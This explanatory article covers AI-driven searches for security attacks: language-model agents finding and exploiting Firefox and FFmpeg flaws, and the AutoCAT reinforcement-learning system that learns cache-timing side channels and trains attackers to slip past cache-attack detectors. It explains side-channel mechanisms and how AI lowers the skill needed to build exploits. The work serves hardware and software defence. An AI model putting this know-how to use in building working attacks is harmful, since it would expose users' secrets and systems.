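# AI-generated attack sequences in cybersecurity: how they help human experts and how they could help attackers

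## What an attack sequence is and how a machine can search for one

Computer security researchers often look for ways to break a system so that its makers can repair it before an attacker finds the same way in. Programs now do part of this search by trying actions on a processor, a browser or a phone and returning the ones that break something. A human analyst then has to work out what the program found, why it works and whether anyone has seen it before.

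### From flaw to fix

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or hardware that an attacker could use. An exploit is an input or program that uses it. Turning a vulnerability into an exploit can be difficult, as a case from the Firefox web browser shows. In February 2026 Anthropic, an AI company, used its model Claude Opus 4.6 to search Firefox's source code and found 22 vulnerabilities in two weeks. Mozilla, the browser's maker, rated 14 of them high-severity. The first took twenty minutes to find. It was a memory error that could let an attacker overwrite data with content of their choosing. One Anthropic researcher reproduced it on a separate virtual machine, two more checked it, and the team sent Mozilla a report with a proposed fix.

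Anthropic then asked the model to write exploits for the flaws it had found. Several hundred attempts, costing about $4,000, produced two. Both worked only in a test environment where the researchers had removed some of the browser's protections, including the sandbox, a barrier that limits how far an intruder can get. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* points out that real attackers generally have to chain several exploits together to get past such layers. But the gap between finding flaws and exploiting them has narrowed quickly. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with a newer Anthropic model and got working exploits 181 times.

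A proof of concept is an exploit written to show that a vulnerability is real. Running it again later to confirm, measure or demonstrate the flaw is called a replay. Such evidence matters a great deal to whoever receives the report. According to Mozilla's *Hardening Firefox with Anthropic’s Red Team*, each report came with a minimal test case that let engineers reproduce the problem, and the first fixes began to land within hours. The reports still needed triage, which means checking the findings, discarding false ones and ranking the rest by severity. Of the 112 reports Anthropic submitted, 90 concerned bugs other than the 22 vulnerabilities.

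The Firefox reports followed the custom of coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the maker privately and publishes after an agreed time or a fix. The joint announcement typically leaves out critical details such as the proof of concept, to slow down anyone trying to rebuild the attack, according to CERT/CC's *What is Vulnerability Coordination?*, a guide from a centre that mediates between finders and makers. Mozilla ordinarily keeps its detailed bug reports private for several months after a fix. The delay protects people who update late: Willis (2025), of Google's flaw-hunting team Project Zero, stresses that a flaw is fixed for a user only once that user has installed the update. Project Zero itself gives makers 90 days. The case everyone hopes to avoid is the zero-day, a vulnerability that attackers are already using when it becomes publicly known. (Anthropic uses the word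 more loosely, for any flaw that the software's maintainers do not know about.)

### Sequences and categories

In some attacks, every step is something an ordinary program may do, and the harm comes from the combination rather than from any single faulty line of code. *AutoCAT* (Luo, Xiong and colleagues, 2022), which describes a program that learned such attacks by trial and error, distinguishes attack sequences from attack categories. An attack sequence is an ordered list of actions that together break a security property of one particular system. An attack category is a family of attack sequences that work for the same reason and can be adapted to many systems. Roughly, a sequence is like the moves of one chess game, and a category is like a named tactic.

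Search programs return individual attack sequences, but defenders mostly need categories of attack, because a fix that stops one sequence may not stop similar ones. Luo and colleagues note that defences often fail against new sequences even when these resemble old ones. So far, people have had to work out from the list of actions why an attack works.

### How a cache gives away a secret

The best-studied attack sequences concern the processor cache. Main memory is slow compared with the processor, so the processor keeps copies of data in caches, which are smaller and much faster. Access is quick if the data a program asks for is in the cache (a hit) and slower if the processor has to fetch it from further away (a miss). *MeltdownPrime and SpectrePrime* (Trippel, Lustig and Martonosi, 2018) describes a cache as a group of sets with a few places each. Every memory address belongs to one set,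 and when a set is full, a replacement policy determines which old entry is removed.

This affects only how long a program takes, not what it computes. But programs that should not know each other's secrets often share a cache. Suppose one of them, while encrypting a message, looks up a table entry whose position depends on the secret key. An attacker on the same machine cannot read the key or see the lookup, but can fill part of the cache with their own data, let the victim program run, and then measure how long it takes to read that data back. A slow read means that the victim's lookup pushed some of the attacker's data out, so the lookup must have fallen in that part of the cache. This narrows down the position in the table, and therefore the key.

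Researchers call this category prime+probe. In another category, flush+reload, the attacker and victim share some memory. The attacker removes a shared entry from the cache, waits, and reads it again. Here, a fast read means the victim has loaded the entry in the meantime. Flush+reload is more precise because it identifies a specific entry, while prime+probe identifies only a set.

Both use a side channel, an unintended signal, such as timing, that lets someone infer secret information. When the sender cooperates, so that two programs pass messages by a route nobody designed for the purpose, *Osiris* (Weber, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2021) calls it a covert channel. Side channels became a much larger concern in 2018 with the Spectre and Meltdown attacks. Modern processors carry out some instructions before it is clear whether they should, and discard the results if not, but they don't undo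 the changes to the cache. An attacker can get the processor to access forbidden data in this interval and then recover the data through cache timing.

Flush+reload is simple, but other leaks involve parts of the cache's internal state that timing does not show directly, such as the order in which entries are due for replacement. An attacker has to get the secret into that state and then turn it into something measurable. Luo and colleagues observe that the sequences for doing this are long and hard to work out by hand.

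### Ways of searching

Experts have found most of the known attack categories by hand. To do this, they first need to understand the hardware in detail, and chip makers often keep those details secret. Luo and colleagues cite a figure of up to 100 hours to work out the replacement policy of a single cache by experiment. Progress has been uneven. Caches were already old technology when a researcher reported a timing attack on encryption in 2005. Flush+reload followed in 2014, and researchers were still reporting further kinds of attack in 2022. One reason, according to Weber and colleagues, is that the instruction set of ordinary PC processors alone has several thousand instruction variants, far too many for anyone to test in combination, so the side channels that people find by hand are only a subset of those that exist.

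Fuzzing means testing a system with many automatically generated inputs to see which ones make it misbehave. It relies on volume rather than insight. Osiris is a fuzzer for processors. From a machine-readable list of instructions, it assembles triples (one instruction to reset some internal state, one to change it, and one to measure it) and checks whether the timing differs when it leaves out the middle one. In over 500 hours on five Intel and AMD processors, it found four new side channels and rediscovered some old ones. The simple format limits what Osiris can find. The paper lists twelve known timing side channels, and Osiris cannot find seven of them, including prime+probe. Most of those seven need several instructions in a step or particular memory addresses. Transynther, a tool by Moghimi, Lipp and colleagues, instead mutates known variants of Meltdown. This turned up new variants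 but keeps the search close to the known ones.

Fuzzers for ordinary software have similar blind spots. GitHub's *Bugs that survive the heat of continuous fuzzing* describes 29 new vulnerabilities found in GStreamer, a widely used media library, after seven years of continuous fuzzing. The fuzzers exercised about 19% of its code, and nobody had written more of them. Even fuzzers that cover all the code can miss bugs. In an example from the same article, a fuzzer runs a faulty function 1,910 times without triggering the fault, because only one exact input value triggers it. Fuzzers also usually miss bugs that need gigabytes of input or several seconds to develop, because they have to run quickly to be useful.

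Formal methods search for attacks by reasoning logically about a model of the design rather than by trial. Trippel and colleagues built a tool, later published as CheckMate, that takes formal descriptions of a processor and of the pattern of events that marks an attack, then constructs short programs that produce the pattern. It generated compact versions of Spectre and Meltdown from the flush+reload pattern, and a new variant of each from the prime+probe pattern. The new variants use the messages by which processor cores keep their caches consistent. The team wrote out the Spectre variant as a full program, which recovered data with 99.95% accuracy over 100 runs on a laptop.

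Luo and colleagues object that CheckMate can discover only what its user has specified. That seems a little harsh, given that the two variants were new, but CheckMate does miss any attack outside the supplied pattern. In practice, the model is probably a bigger obstacle than the pattern. An outsider usually cannot get the design of a commercial processor, writing the model takes considerable human effort, and a solver cannot find a leak through a component that the model omits. Finding a leak also does not always yield an attack. Luo and colleagues mention that SecVerilog, a tool that tracks how information flows through a design, flagged one weakness in caches seven years before anyone reported an attack sequence that exploited it.

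Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error, with a numerical reward for good results, and needs no model of the processor's internal design. People still have to supply the processor (a real chip or a simulator), the list of permitted actions, the measurements that come back and the rule for the reward. In *μRL*, Tol, Derya and Sunar (2025) applied the method to two generations of Intel processors. Their program assembled sequences of instructions, ran them, and used the feedback to favour combinations more likely to expose a leak. It found several that leaked data in ways the team had not seen described. The advantage over fuzzing is that each trial informs the next, which matters when the conditions for a leak are rare.

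The reward also limits the search. If it does not register a leak, training steers the search elsewhere. A search that finds nothing proves little, since the method offers no mathematical guarantee, as Luo and colleagues acknowledge. When a sequence does earn a high reward, someone still has to identify the vulnerability behind it. Tol and colleagues list this step, which takes expert knowledge, among their main difficulties.

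The newest way to search is with AI agents, language models that use tools and take many steps towards a goal. Carlini and colleagues gave an agent a program's source code, a running copy in a container cut off from the internet, and a paragraph of instructions asking for a vulnerability. The agent read the code, guessed where a flaw might be and ran the program to check. In FFmpeg, a video library that researchers have fuzzed about as thoroughly as any software, it found a flaw dating from 2010 that ordinary videos never come close to triggering. A careful reader of the code could see the flaw, but random inputs had little chance of triggering it. Mozilla likewise reports classes of logic errors that its fuzzers had missed.

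Language models that look for flaws by reading code can invent plausible ones. Mozilla had tried earlier models on its code, but they raised too many false alarms to be practical. Agents became useful once they could build and run tests to check the flaws they suspected. This works best for memory errors, because an automatic checker can tell real ones from imagined ones. Carlini and colleagues give ease of verification as one reason they concentrated on these errors. Their success may therefore be weaker evidence about flaws that no checker can confirm.

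Agents can also work from documents. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Side-Channel Analysis*, had a language model read system documentation for Apple's iPhone software and propose signals that might reveal what a user is doing. They call such models "fallible hypothesis generators", so a separate step checked whether each proposed signal existed, whether an ordinary app could measure it, and whether it distinguished one activity from another. The system found 39 previously unreported signals, which the team disclosed to Apple in January 2026. It covers only signals that the operating system exposes to apps. Finding leaks that require direct access to the hardware would take new measurements and checks.

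Agents can run experiments when they have neither code nor documentation. In *ProcReverser*, Lyu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) gave a team of agents a question about a processor and let them run programs on it. The questions were about properties that Spectre-type attacks depend on, so the answers could help someone develop an attack or a defence, but they are not attack sequences. On a commercial chip for which the answers were independently known, 81.3% of attempts reached the right answer. During testing, the researchers noticed that the analysis agent sometimes settled on an interpretation while overlooking control measurements that could have ruled it out. They added a step that registers predictions before the experiment and withholds the evidence if it fits more than one answer, a rule that might also help human experimenters.

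### Who should search, and what happens to the results

All these methods are dual-use, meaning that the same tool or knowledge can serve both protection and harm. Carlini and colleagues report that their own model got better at exploiting vulnerabilities as it got better at repairing them. They also recall that people feared early large-scale fuzzers would help attackers, that the fuzzers did help them, and that fuzzing has since become a standard part of defence.

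AI has reduced the skill a user needs to find and exploit flaws. When Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, its programme for giving selected defenders early access to its new model, it wrote that this work used to take expertise that only a few people had. Engineers at the company with no formal security training asked the model to find a serious vulnerability in the evening and had a complete, working exploit by morning. The survey *LLM agents security duality* (2026) reports that agents also reduce the knowledge and cost required for side-channel attacks. A developer can restrict access to a model that it runs itself, but not to an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without the developer's supervision.

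People who agree on how the tools work still disagree about who should run them and whether the attack sequences they produce should go to the product's maker, a closed group of defenders or everyone. CERT/CC describes coordinated disclosure as a process in which the finder of a flaw keeps asking what to do with the knowledge and whom else to tell, until no further action or notification is needed. It adds that different parties answer these questions differently. These questions arise once someone has found a flaw, but automated search also raises the earlier question of whether that person should have been looking for one.

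## A worked example: a program that learned cache-timing attacks

AutoCAT is a program that searches for attack sequences against processor caches. Luo and colleagues, from Cornell University, Virginia Tech, Meta and Intel, described it in 2022 and presented the work in 2023 at HPCA, a leading conference on computer architecture. AutoCAT is still a useful example because the paper describes how the program produced its sequences, how people analysed them and how they were then used on real processors. The paper also includes an example sequence for every cache in its main tests, so readers can check the analysis themselves.

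People set up the search by choosing a simulated or real cache and deciding which memory addresses the attacker and the victim may use. They also decide whether the two share memory and whether the attacker may remove entries from the cache directly. These choices largely determine which attacks the program can find. Without shared memory, for instance, flush+reload is impossible but prime+probe still works.

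### The guessing game

Luo and colleagues turned the attack into a game. At the start of each round, the computer randomly picks a secret address for the victim program to read. The learning program, called the agent, plays the attacker. On each turn it can read one of its own addresses and find out whether the read was a hit or a miss, trigger the victim's secret read, or guess the secret address. A guess ends the round. In some versions the agent can also flush entries from the cache, and in others the secret is whether the victim reads anything at all.

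The agent receives only a record of its own actions and the hits and misses that followed. It never sees the victim's address or how long the victim's read took. A neural network takes this record and assigns a probability to each possible next action. Early in training, its choices are little better than random. Without using any example attacks, the training algorithm adjusts the network over many thousands of rounds so that actions from high-scoring rounds become more likely.

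A right guess earns 1 point, a wrong guess loses 1, and every action before the guess loses 0.01. There is also a large penalty for letting a round run too long, because otherwise an agent could score better by stalling than by guessing. Guessing blindly among four addresses loses half a point on average, the same as fifty idle actions.

The smallest cache in the tests shows how these rewards shape an attack. It has four sets with room for one entry each. The victim and the attacker each have four addresses, one per set, and the victim reads one of its four. A textbook prime+probe attack takes nine actions to fill all four sets with the attacker's data, trigger the victim, and read the attacker's addresses again. The slow read identifies the set that the victim used, so the guess is always right, and the score is 1 − 9 × 0.01 = 0.91.

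The agent found a seven-action version that scores 0.93. This version fills only three of the sets, triggers the victim, and checks the same three. If a read is slow, the victim used that set, and if all three are fast, the victim must have used the fourth. The table compares both attacks with cruder strategies, whose average scores follow from the same rules.

| Sets the attacker watches | Actions before the guess | Chance of a right guess | Average score |
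|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 25% | −0.50 |
| One | 3 | 50% | −0.03 |
| Two | 5 | 75% | 0.45 |
| Three (the agent's attack) | 7 | 100% | 0.93 |
| Four (the textbook attack) | 9 | 100% | 0.91 |

A wrong guess scores two points less than a right one, which equals the penalty for 200 actions, so accuracy matters far more than brevity. The small penalty per action affects the choice only between attacks that are about equally reliable. Here the penalty is enough to make the agent drop the fourth set and keep the third.

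The saving is not a deep insight. Luo and colleagues explain that people usually write these attacks as loops over every set, because loops are convenient to program, and anyone who wanted a shorter version could have found one. But the agent had no textbook version to shorten, and it found both the prime+probe principle and the shortcut from the score alone.

In a longer version of the game, the agent had 160 actions in which to guess one secret after another. It averaged 0.229 guesses per action, compared with 0.1625 for the textbook attack, which made it about 41% faster. Its guesses were right 98.9% of the time, while the textbook attack was always right. Most of the speed advantage came from guessing as soon as a slow read revealed the secret, instead of making the remaining reads first as the textbook attack does.

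The agent does not always find the shortest attack. On a cache with eight sets, it settled on a sequence with some unnecessary actions. Luo and colleagues attribute this to training that converges on a reliable solution before it reaches the best one. The attack still works, but the unnecessary actions make it harder for a person to see which steps matter.

### Learning compared with blind search

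A program could also try sequences at random until one worked. Luo and colleagues estimate how long this would take for prime+probe on a single cache set with N places (an "N-way" set). On average, a blind search has to try M sequences before it finds one that works, where

M = 2(N + 1)^(2N + 1) / (N!)²

The numerator is the number of possible sequences. At each of 2N + 1 positions the program can read one of N addresses or trigger the victim, and at the end it makes one of two guesses. The denominator is the number of sequences that succeed, since the program may fill the N places in any order and check them again in any order. For an eight-way set, M is about 20.5 million. Each sequence takes 18 steps, so a blind search needs about 369 million steps, whereas the agent converged within about one million.

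The gap widens quickly as caches grow. The same formula gives about 1.6 trillion steps for a twelve-way set, which some recent Intel processors have in their fastest cache. It gives only about 68,000 for a four-way set, fewer than a learner is likely to need.

Later measurements suggest that the figure of one million is optimistic. Nakanishi and Akiyama (2025), in *Efficient RL-based Cache Vulnerability Exploration by Penalizing Useless Agent Actions*, reran AutoCAT on the same range of simulated caches, ten times each. Without flushing, the agent took an average of 11.4 million actions for an eight-way set and 3.0 million for a four-way set. Part of the difference is probably because they used a simpler network than most of the original results used and stopped only when every guess in a training period was right. Even so, 11.4 million is about one thirtieth of the blind-search estimate.

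The estimate also covers only prime+probe. If the rules allow flushing and the victim either reads one known address or does nothing, flush+reload takes three actions before the guess, and a blind search would find it very quickly. Learning therefore helps most with long attacks on large caches.

### What the search found

Luo and colleagues tested 17 simulated configurations, varying the number and size of the cache sets, the addresses available to each side, and whether the attacker could flush. Three configurations included a prefetcher, a component that loads data before a program requests it, which disturbs the attacker's measurements. Two had a pair of processor cores, one for the attacker and one for the victim, that shared a second level of cache. The agent found a working attack in every configuration.

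All 17 published examples belong to attack categories that researchers already knew, although one of them mixes two categories.

| Attack category | How the attacker learns the secret | Configurations |
|---|---|---|
| Flush+reload | Flushes shared data, then checks whether the victim has loaded it again | 6 |
| Prime+probe | Fills the cache, then checks which of its own data the victim pushed out | 5 |
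| Evict+reload | As flush+reload, but pushes the shared data out by loading other data | 3 |
| Replacement order | Infers the victim's read from which entry the cache removes next | 2 |
| Evict+reload and prime+probe together | Combines both checks in one sequence | 1 |

The set-up of each configuration limits which attacks can work, and the team had listed the expected categories for each one. In several configurations, only one known category was possible. The tests therefore mainly show that the agent can rediscover attacks experts already know, across many different caches, without being told how each cache works. In two configurations where both prime+probe and a replacement-order attack were possible, the agent chose the replacement-order attack, which was shorter.

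The team also trained the agent on real hardware, testing seven set-ups at different cache levels on three Intel processors from successive generations. For five of these set-ups, Intel has not officially documented the replacement policy, which an expert would normally have to work out before adapting a known attack. That step alone can take an expert up to 100 hours, whereas the agent found effective sequences within several hours. When the researchers repeated each sequence 1,000 times on the same processor, the guesses were right 99.3% to 100% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

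All seven sequences were replacement-order attacks, and most of them differed in detail because the processors' policies differed. The attack category was known, but someone still had to find a version that worked on each chip. The program found these versions, which is perhaps the most practical result in the paper.

The conditions were easier than those a real attacker would face. The attacker and victim ran inside a single process on the same core, and an existing research tool, CacheQuery, gave the agent clean access to one cache set at a time. In three of the seven set-ups, the researchers also limited the processor's large outer cache to four or eight places. Learning action by action was too slow and too sensitive to noise, so they ran each round as a batch and revealed the timings only when the agent was about to guess.

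### From a trained network to a named attack

Training produces a neural network, so Luo and colleagues had to run the trained agent again and record its actions to get a sequence that a person can read. During training, the agent varies its choices to explore. Once its average score had settled above zero, they ran it without this variation, a step they call deterministic replay.

This works only if the cache behaves the same way each time. Some caches choose at random which entry to remove, so no fixed list of actions always succeeds against them. The agent can still succeed because it chooses each action based on the hits and misses so far. For one such cache, the team reported that the agent guessed right between 94% and 98% of the time over 100 runs, depending on the size of the penalty for each action. The attack in this case is a rule for reacting to the cache, and any recorded sequence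 is one example of that rule in use.

Luo and colleagues then inspected and classified the sequences by hand and decided whether any were new. This requires an analyst to follow the state of the cache through the list of actions, work out which steps carry the secret, and compare the mechanism with published attacks. The paper describes no automatic check for novelty.

Computer architects had proposed a cache that lets a program lock its data in place, so that an attacker cannot push it out. He and Lee (2017) analysed a simplified model of this design and concluded that it was secure when the attacker and victim share no memory. The agent found a leak in that situation after about an hour of training. Because the analysts knew the literature, they recognised the leak as one that Xiong and Szefer (2019) had already described in *Leaking Information Through Cache LRU States*, along with a way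 to close it.

Xiong and Szefer's main observation is that a cache has to remember the order in which programs have used its entries so that it can choose which one to remove, most commonly the least recently used (LRU). Every read changes this order, even a fast one that brings in no new data, so the order can carry a secret even when the contents of the cache stay the same. He and Lee's model tracked which entries were in the cache but left out the order. An agent searching on a simulator that included the order could find the leak without anyone suspecting that the order mattered, but a simulator without it would have hidden the leak from the agent too.

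In the simulator, the agent also got past several proposed attack detectors. One sequence from those tests did not match any published attack, but it combined two known ones. When the researchers split it into parts, they saw that each part was a version of one of Xiong and Szefer's attacks. The parts overlapped, so that some actions served two measurements at once. The researchers recognised this arrangement from Streamline, a fast covert channel that Saileshwar, Fletcher and Qureshi published in 2021.

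The agent found the combination, but in a messy form and for a small simulated cache. Luo and colleagues recognised it, isolated the useful stretch of the sequence, and rebuilt it as a regular pattern that could repeat indefinitely and that others could understand and test. They named the result StealthyStreamline. The paper presents this attack as AutoCAT's discovery, though it is not quite what the program returned.

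They were unusually well placed to do so because Wenjie Xiong, joint lead author of the AutoCAT paper, had helped to invent one of the two parent attacks. An analyst who did not know the replacement-order attacks might have seen only a long list of reads and perhaps set it aside as an untidy version of something familiar. Xiong's expertise probably helped a lot in recognizing the attack, though it is hard to tell how much from a single case.

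A later description of the work therefore seems too strong. UT Austin's *Securing Computer Systems using AI Methods and for AI Applications* (2024), the announcement for a January 2025 talk by Luo, describes AI as exploring and detecting vulnerabilities "without the need for human experts". That is a fair description of AutoCAT's search, but experts built the game and interpreted the results, and the one new attack needed more of their work than any of the others.

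### Running the attack on real processors

Deterministic replay shows what the trained agent does, but not whether the resulting sequence works on a real machine, where other activity disturbs the timing and the cache may behave differently from the simulator. To test that, the researchers ran the sequence itself on a real processor and measured the outcome. The 1,000 repetitions on the three Intel chips were a simple form of this test. For StealthyStreamline, the team built a complete covert channel and measured how fast it could carry a message.

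Running the sequence on real processors took more work by hand. The original sequence was for a cache set with four places, but those processors' sets had eight or twelve, so the researchers extended the pattern. They made one version that carried two bits at a time and another that carried three. The three-bit version produced too many errors because real processors only approximate the ideal replacement order. The researchers then put the sequence into an existing open-source template, which handled practical matters the agent had not learned, such as calibration and timing.

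They tested the two-bit version on four Intel machines running Linux, with features such as prefetching left on. On each machine, they sent a random 2,048-bit message 100 times and counted the bits that arrived wrong. For comparison, they did the same with an attack of Xiong and Szefer's type. The table gives the speeds at which the average error rate stayed below 5%.

| Processor | Places per cache set | Earlier attack (megabits per second) | StealthyStreamline (megabits per second) | Published gain |
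|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core i7-6700 | 8 | 3.6 | 4.5 | 22% |
| Xeon E5-2687W v2 | 8 | 6.2 | 7.7 | 24% |
| Core i5-11600K | 12 | 3.4 | 5.7 | 67% |
| Xeon W-1350P | 12 | 2.1 | 3.7 | 71% |

The 71% gain in the paper's abstract is accurately described as "up to", but it comes from the best of four machines. The gain depends heavily on the size of the cache set, because timing a read takes longer than making one, and StealthyStreamline has to time a smaller share of its reads on larger sets. Both twelve-way processors were recent models at the time, so the larger gains were more relevant to new machines.

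The sender and receiver were cooperating parts of one process, so these speeds do not show how fast an attacker could steal a key from an uncooperative victim. *Practice Makes (Im)Perfect* (Fayolle, De Almeida Braga and Geimer, 2026) reviews how researchers measure such attacks and criticises the habit of using covert-channel speed as a stand-in for how dangerous an attack is. The review covers 83 papers from 2014 to 2024, including those on both of StealthyStreamline's parent attacks but not the AutoCAT paper.

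The most common fault they found was an unfair comparison with earlier work, in 35 of the 52 papers that made one. Most of these 35 papers compared their own speeds with figures that other teams had measured on different machines. This can be very misleading, as the replacement-order attacks show. Xiong and Szefer reported up to 600 kilobits per second for each cache set in 2019, while Luo and colleagues measured between 2.1 and 6.2 megabits per second for an attack of the same type. If Luo's team had compared StealthyStreamline with the published figure, it would have looked at least six times faster. Instead they ran the earlier attack on the same four machines, so the gains of 22% to 71% are a fair comparison as far as speed goes.

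Fayolle and colleagues also checked whether attacks had been tested while other programs competed for the same hardware. In 51 of the 81 papers to which this applied, such testing was partial or missing. AutoCAT has a similar gap. Luo and colleagues ran their tests in an ordinary operating environment and reported the errors, but they did not measure how the errors changed as the machine became busier. They also tested only Intel processors. StealthyStreamline clearly works and is faster than its predecessor under these conditions, but how useful it would be on a crowded server is still unknown.

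The team also tried StealthyStreamline in a Spectre attack, where it carried the secret data out of the processor, and then released the code for both StealthyStreamline and the search. According to the accompanying notes, someone with a suitable Intel machine needs about ten minutes to prepare the StealthyStreamline test and another ten to run it. The search had required graphics processors, many hours of training and a group of specialists to interpret the output, but repeating the finished demonstration requires almost none of this.

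### Limits, and a faster search

Luo and colleagues name analysing the results as one of the main challenges, because an agent can produce many sequences and people had to go through them by hand. The team planned to train a program to recognise the type of each attack. That would help with sorting, but a program that learns from known categories might well do poorly on sequences that fit none of them, which matter most.

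Scale is another problem. The agent trained on small caches, and people then extended the results to larger ones. This is reasonable for a single level of cache, since its sets all work in much the same way. Luo and colleagues say they still need to find out how well the approach works on large caches with several levels. On real hardware, their tool could reach only one cache set at a time, so it could not find attacks that depend on several sets.

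The game also leaves out much of what makes an attack difficult in practice. The agent decides exactly when the victim runs, which real attackers usually cannot do, and it does not have to build an accurate timer or filter out background noise. Luo and colleagues rely on published techniques for these steps and argue that attackers handle them in much the same way whatever the attack sequence. This is a fair division of labour, but it means that AutoCAT automates only part of developing an attack.

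The team hoped to extend the method to leaks outside the cache, and Tol and colleagues have since done so for processor instructions. *MACTA* (Cui, Yang and colleagues, 2023) built on AutoCAT to train attackers and detectors together. Nakanishi and Akiyama worked on how much computation the search takes. On their machine, which had two 40-core processors and a graphics card, a single training run took over two hours and yielded one sequence. When they repeated the training on the same cache, they sometimes got fundamentally different attacks. One successful run therefore reveals little about how many other attacks a cache allows, and a thorough test requires many runs.

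Nakanishi and Akiyama see the slowness of such security tests as a serious obstacle for chip makers, who would ideally run them before manufacturing but have little time to do so. They cite a 2020 industry survey in which checking that a chip works correctly took up 56% of project time on average, and 68% of projects were behind schedule.

The researchers tried to stop the agent from wasting actions. They call an action useless if it leaves the cache unchanged, as when the agent flushes an entry that is not there. In the original AutoCAT, between 16% and 43% of actions were useless, depending on the cache. The researchers added a small penalty for each useless action and retrained the agent on the 17 configurations.

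Training became faster in 11 of the 17 configurations. The average reduction in training time was 4.84% (a geometric mean over the 16 configurations in which the original program converged). The largest reduction was 28%, on an eight-way set where the attacker could flush entries. In the worst case, training took 57% longer.

Nakanishi and Akiyama suspect that in this worst case the penalty discouraged actions that the agent needed. The victim could read any of eight addresses, so the agent had to ensure that all eight were absent from the cache before it let the victim run. Flushing an address that is already absent changes nothing in the cache, but it guarantees that the address is absent. Reducing the share of useless actions also did not reliably speed up training. In one configuration their share fell by ten percentage points, but the total number of actions rose from 6.1 million to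 10.9 million and training took about 9% longer.

For now, the improvement works only in simulation. The program has to compare the full state of the cache before and after each action, and on a real processor, checking that state could change it.

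## The case for giving analysts automated attack search

Luo and colleagues built AutoCAT because they thought people were testing processors too narrowly. Security reviews at the time relied largely on human judgement, randomised tests and published attacks, and leaks could go unnoticed for years. A search program can improve on this without being better than an expert at finding attacks. It must use few enough resources to run often and produce attacks that the designer of a defence did not have in mind.

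### Scarce experts

Fu, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *AMuLeT*, point out that computer architects, who design hardware defences, often lack the expertise to check them with formal methods. One existing tool requires them to rewrite the defence in a special modelling language. Other researchers have broken many published defences against Spectre, often within months, and some chip makers' own defences have also failed.

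Experts also tend to look for new attacks near earlier discoveries. According to Luo and colleagues, hand-built models of cache attacks still cover only which data the cache holds. The locked cache passed a formal analysis because that analysis had the same limitation.

The case for automated search seems stronger for saving experts labour than for finding attacks they would not have thought to look for. AutoCAT quickly adapted known attacks to unfamiliar chips, which is slow work for an expert, but almost all the attacks it found belonged to known categories.

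### Testing designs before they ship

Nobody can add a hardware defence to a chip already in use, as Kosasih noted in *A Tale of Unrealized Hope* (2023). The best time to find a leak is therefore while the design can still change, and a program can repeat its search after every change with little extra human work.

AMuLeT does this for proposed defences against Spectre. Architects usually try out such defences in a simulator, and the tool tests them there. It starts from a leakage contract, which states what a program may reveal through side effects such as timing. A typical contract lets an observer learn which addresses a program reads, but not the values stored there. The tool generates short random programs and runs each one on pairs of inputs that should look the same to an observer under the contract. If the simulated cache ends up in a different state, the defence has leaked more than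 it should. In symbols, a program p and two inputs i and i′ violate the contract if

C(p, i) = C(p, i′) but T(p, i) ≠ T(p, i′)

where C is what the contract lets an observer see and T is what an attacker could actually see. Both runs start with the processor in the same state.

Fu and colleagues tested four defences dating from 2018 to 2024 and found nine flaws within three hours. Of the six that were new, three were programming errors, which are fairly easy to fix, and the team classed the other three as design vulnerabilities. The code for SpecLFB, the newest defence, contained an undocumented optimisation that left some reads unprotected. All four defences were research prototypes in a simulator, so a coding error in one of them may not carry over to a finished chip. But a design flaw probably would, and an architect would want to know about it at the prototype stage.

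A similar search can run later in development, once engineers have a full description of the hardware. Geier, Hajipour and Reineke (2025), in *Coverage-Guided Pre-Silicon Fuzzing of Open-Source Processors based on Leakage Contracts*, simulated two copies of the same processor running the same program with different secret data. Their fuzzer favoured test programs that made the internal states of the two copies diverge in new ways. On the more complex of two open-source processors, reaching more of these states helped the fuzzer find leaks faster. This guidance requires access to the design, so a chip maker can search better than an outsider.

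### Defences tested only against known attacks

Luo and colleagues also used AutoCAT to test attack detectors. One followed the approach of Cyclone, a 2019 detector that checks whether programs repeatedly displace each other's data in the cache. The team trained a standard classifier on records of ordinary programs and of the textbook prime+probe attack, and it distinguished the two with 98.8% accuracy. They then tested it on attacks that AutoCAT had generated.

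| Attacker | Attacks detected | Guesses per action |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook prime+probe | 99.7% | 0.1625 |
| AutoCAT, trained without the detector | 71.5% | 0.228 |
| AutoCAT, trained against the detector | 0.3% | 0.168 |

The trained attacker lost about a quarter of its speed by evading the detector, but it was still slightly faster than the textbook attack. The middle row is an average of three training runs, which ranged from 34% to 91%, so even attackers trained without the detector sometimes escaped it. Another detector, which looks for cache conflicts that recur at regular intervals, also failed once the attacker was trained to avoid it.

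The tests used the team's own versions of the detectors and a very small simulated cache, and the attacker could practise without limit. A real attacker might not get that much feedback. But if the detector is part of a product, an attacker can buy one and practise on it privately, and a serious attacker probably would.

Kosasih reached a similar conclusion by reviewing 48 papers on detectors that use a processor's built-in event counters. The evaluations commonly assumed weak attackers and often used simple proofs of concept, and the good results did not carry over to more sophisticated attacks. This strongly supports better testing. A skilled person could also supply the harder attacks, but a program can produce a new set for every defence.

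### Training a detector on generated attacks

Besides exposing weak detectors, generated attacks can help train better ones. *MACTA*, from 2023, added a detector that also learns to AutoCAT's guessing game. The detector watches every read that two programs make to a shared cache and decides after each step whether to stop them. In half of the training rounds, the programs are an attacker and a victim, and in the rest, both are harmless and replay memory records from standard benchmark programs.

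A round lasts up to 64 steps. If the detector stops an attack, it earns a reward that grows with the number of steps remaining. It loses 320 points for stopping harmless programs and 10 for each secret the attacker guesses, so it has to act quickly while avoiding false alarms.

The simplest way to train the two sides is to let them take turns, each learning to beat the other's latest version. This can lead to cycling, as when a rock-paper-scissors player always picks the move that beats the opponent's last one. A detector trained this way caught the attacker it trained against in 98.3% of rounds, but caught attackers trained the same way in separate runs in only 6.4%.

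MACTA avoids much of this problem with population-based training, which keeps a pool of earlier versions of each player. The attacker trains first, and the system saves copies of it at several stages. The detector then trains against these copies, which are drawn at random with equal probability. Copies of the detector go into a second pool, the attacker trains against those, and the cycle repeats as both pools grow. Because each side keeps facing old opponents, neither can do well by learning to counter only the latest one.

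The table shows how often three of the tested detectors raised an alarm. The attackers came from separate training runs, so they were new to the detectors.

| Detector | Textbook prime+probe | AutoCAT attackers | MACTA attackers | Harmless programs (false alarms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclone-style classifier | 99.5% (trained on this attack) | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.4% |
| Trained by taking turns | 0.9% | 7.3% | 8.4% | 0.4% |
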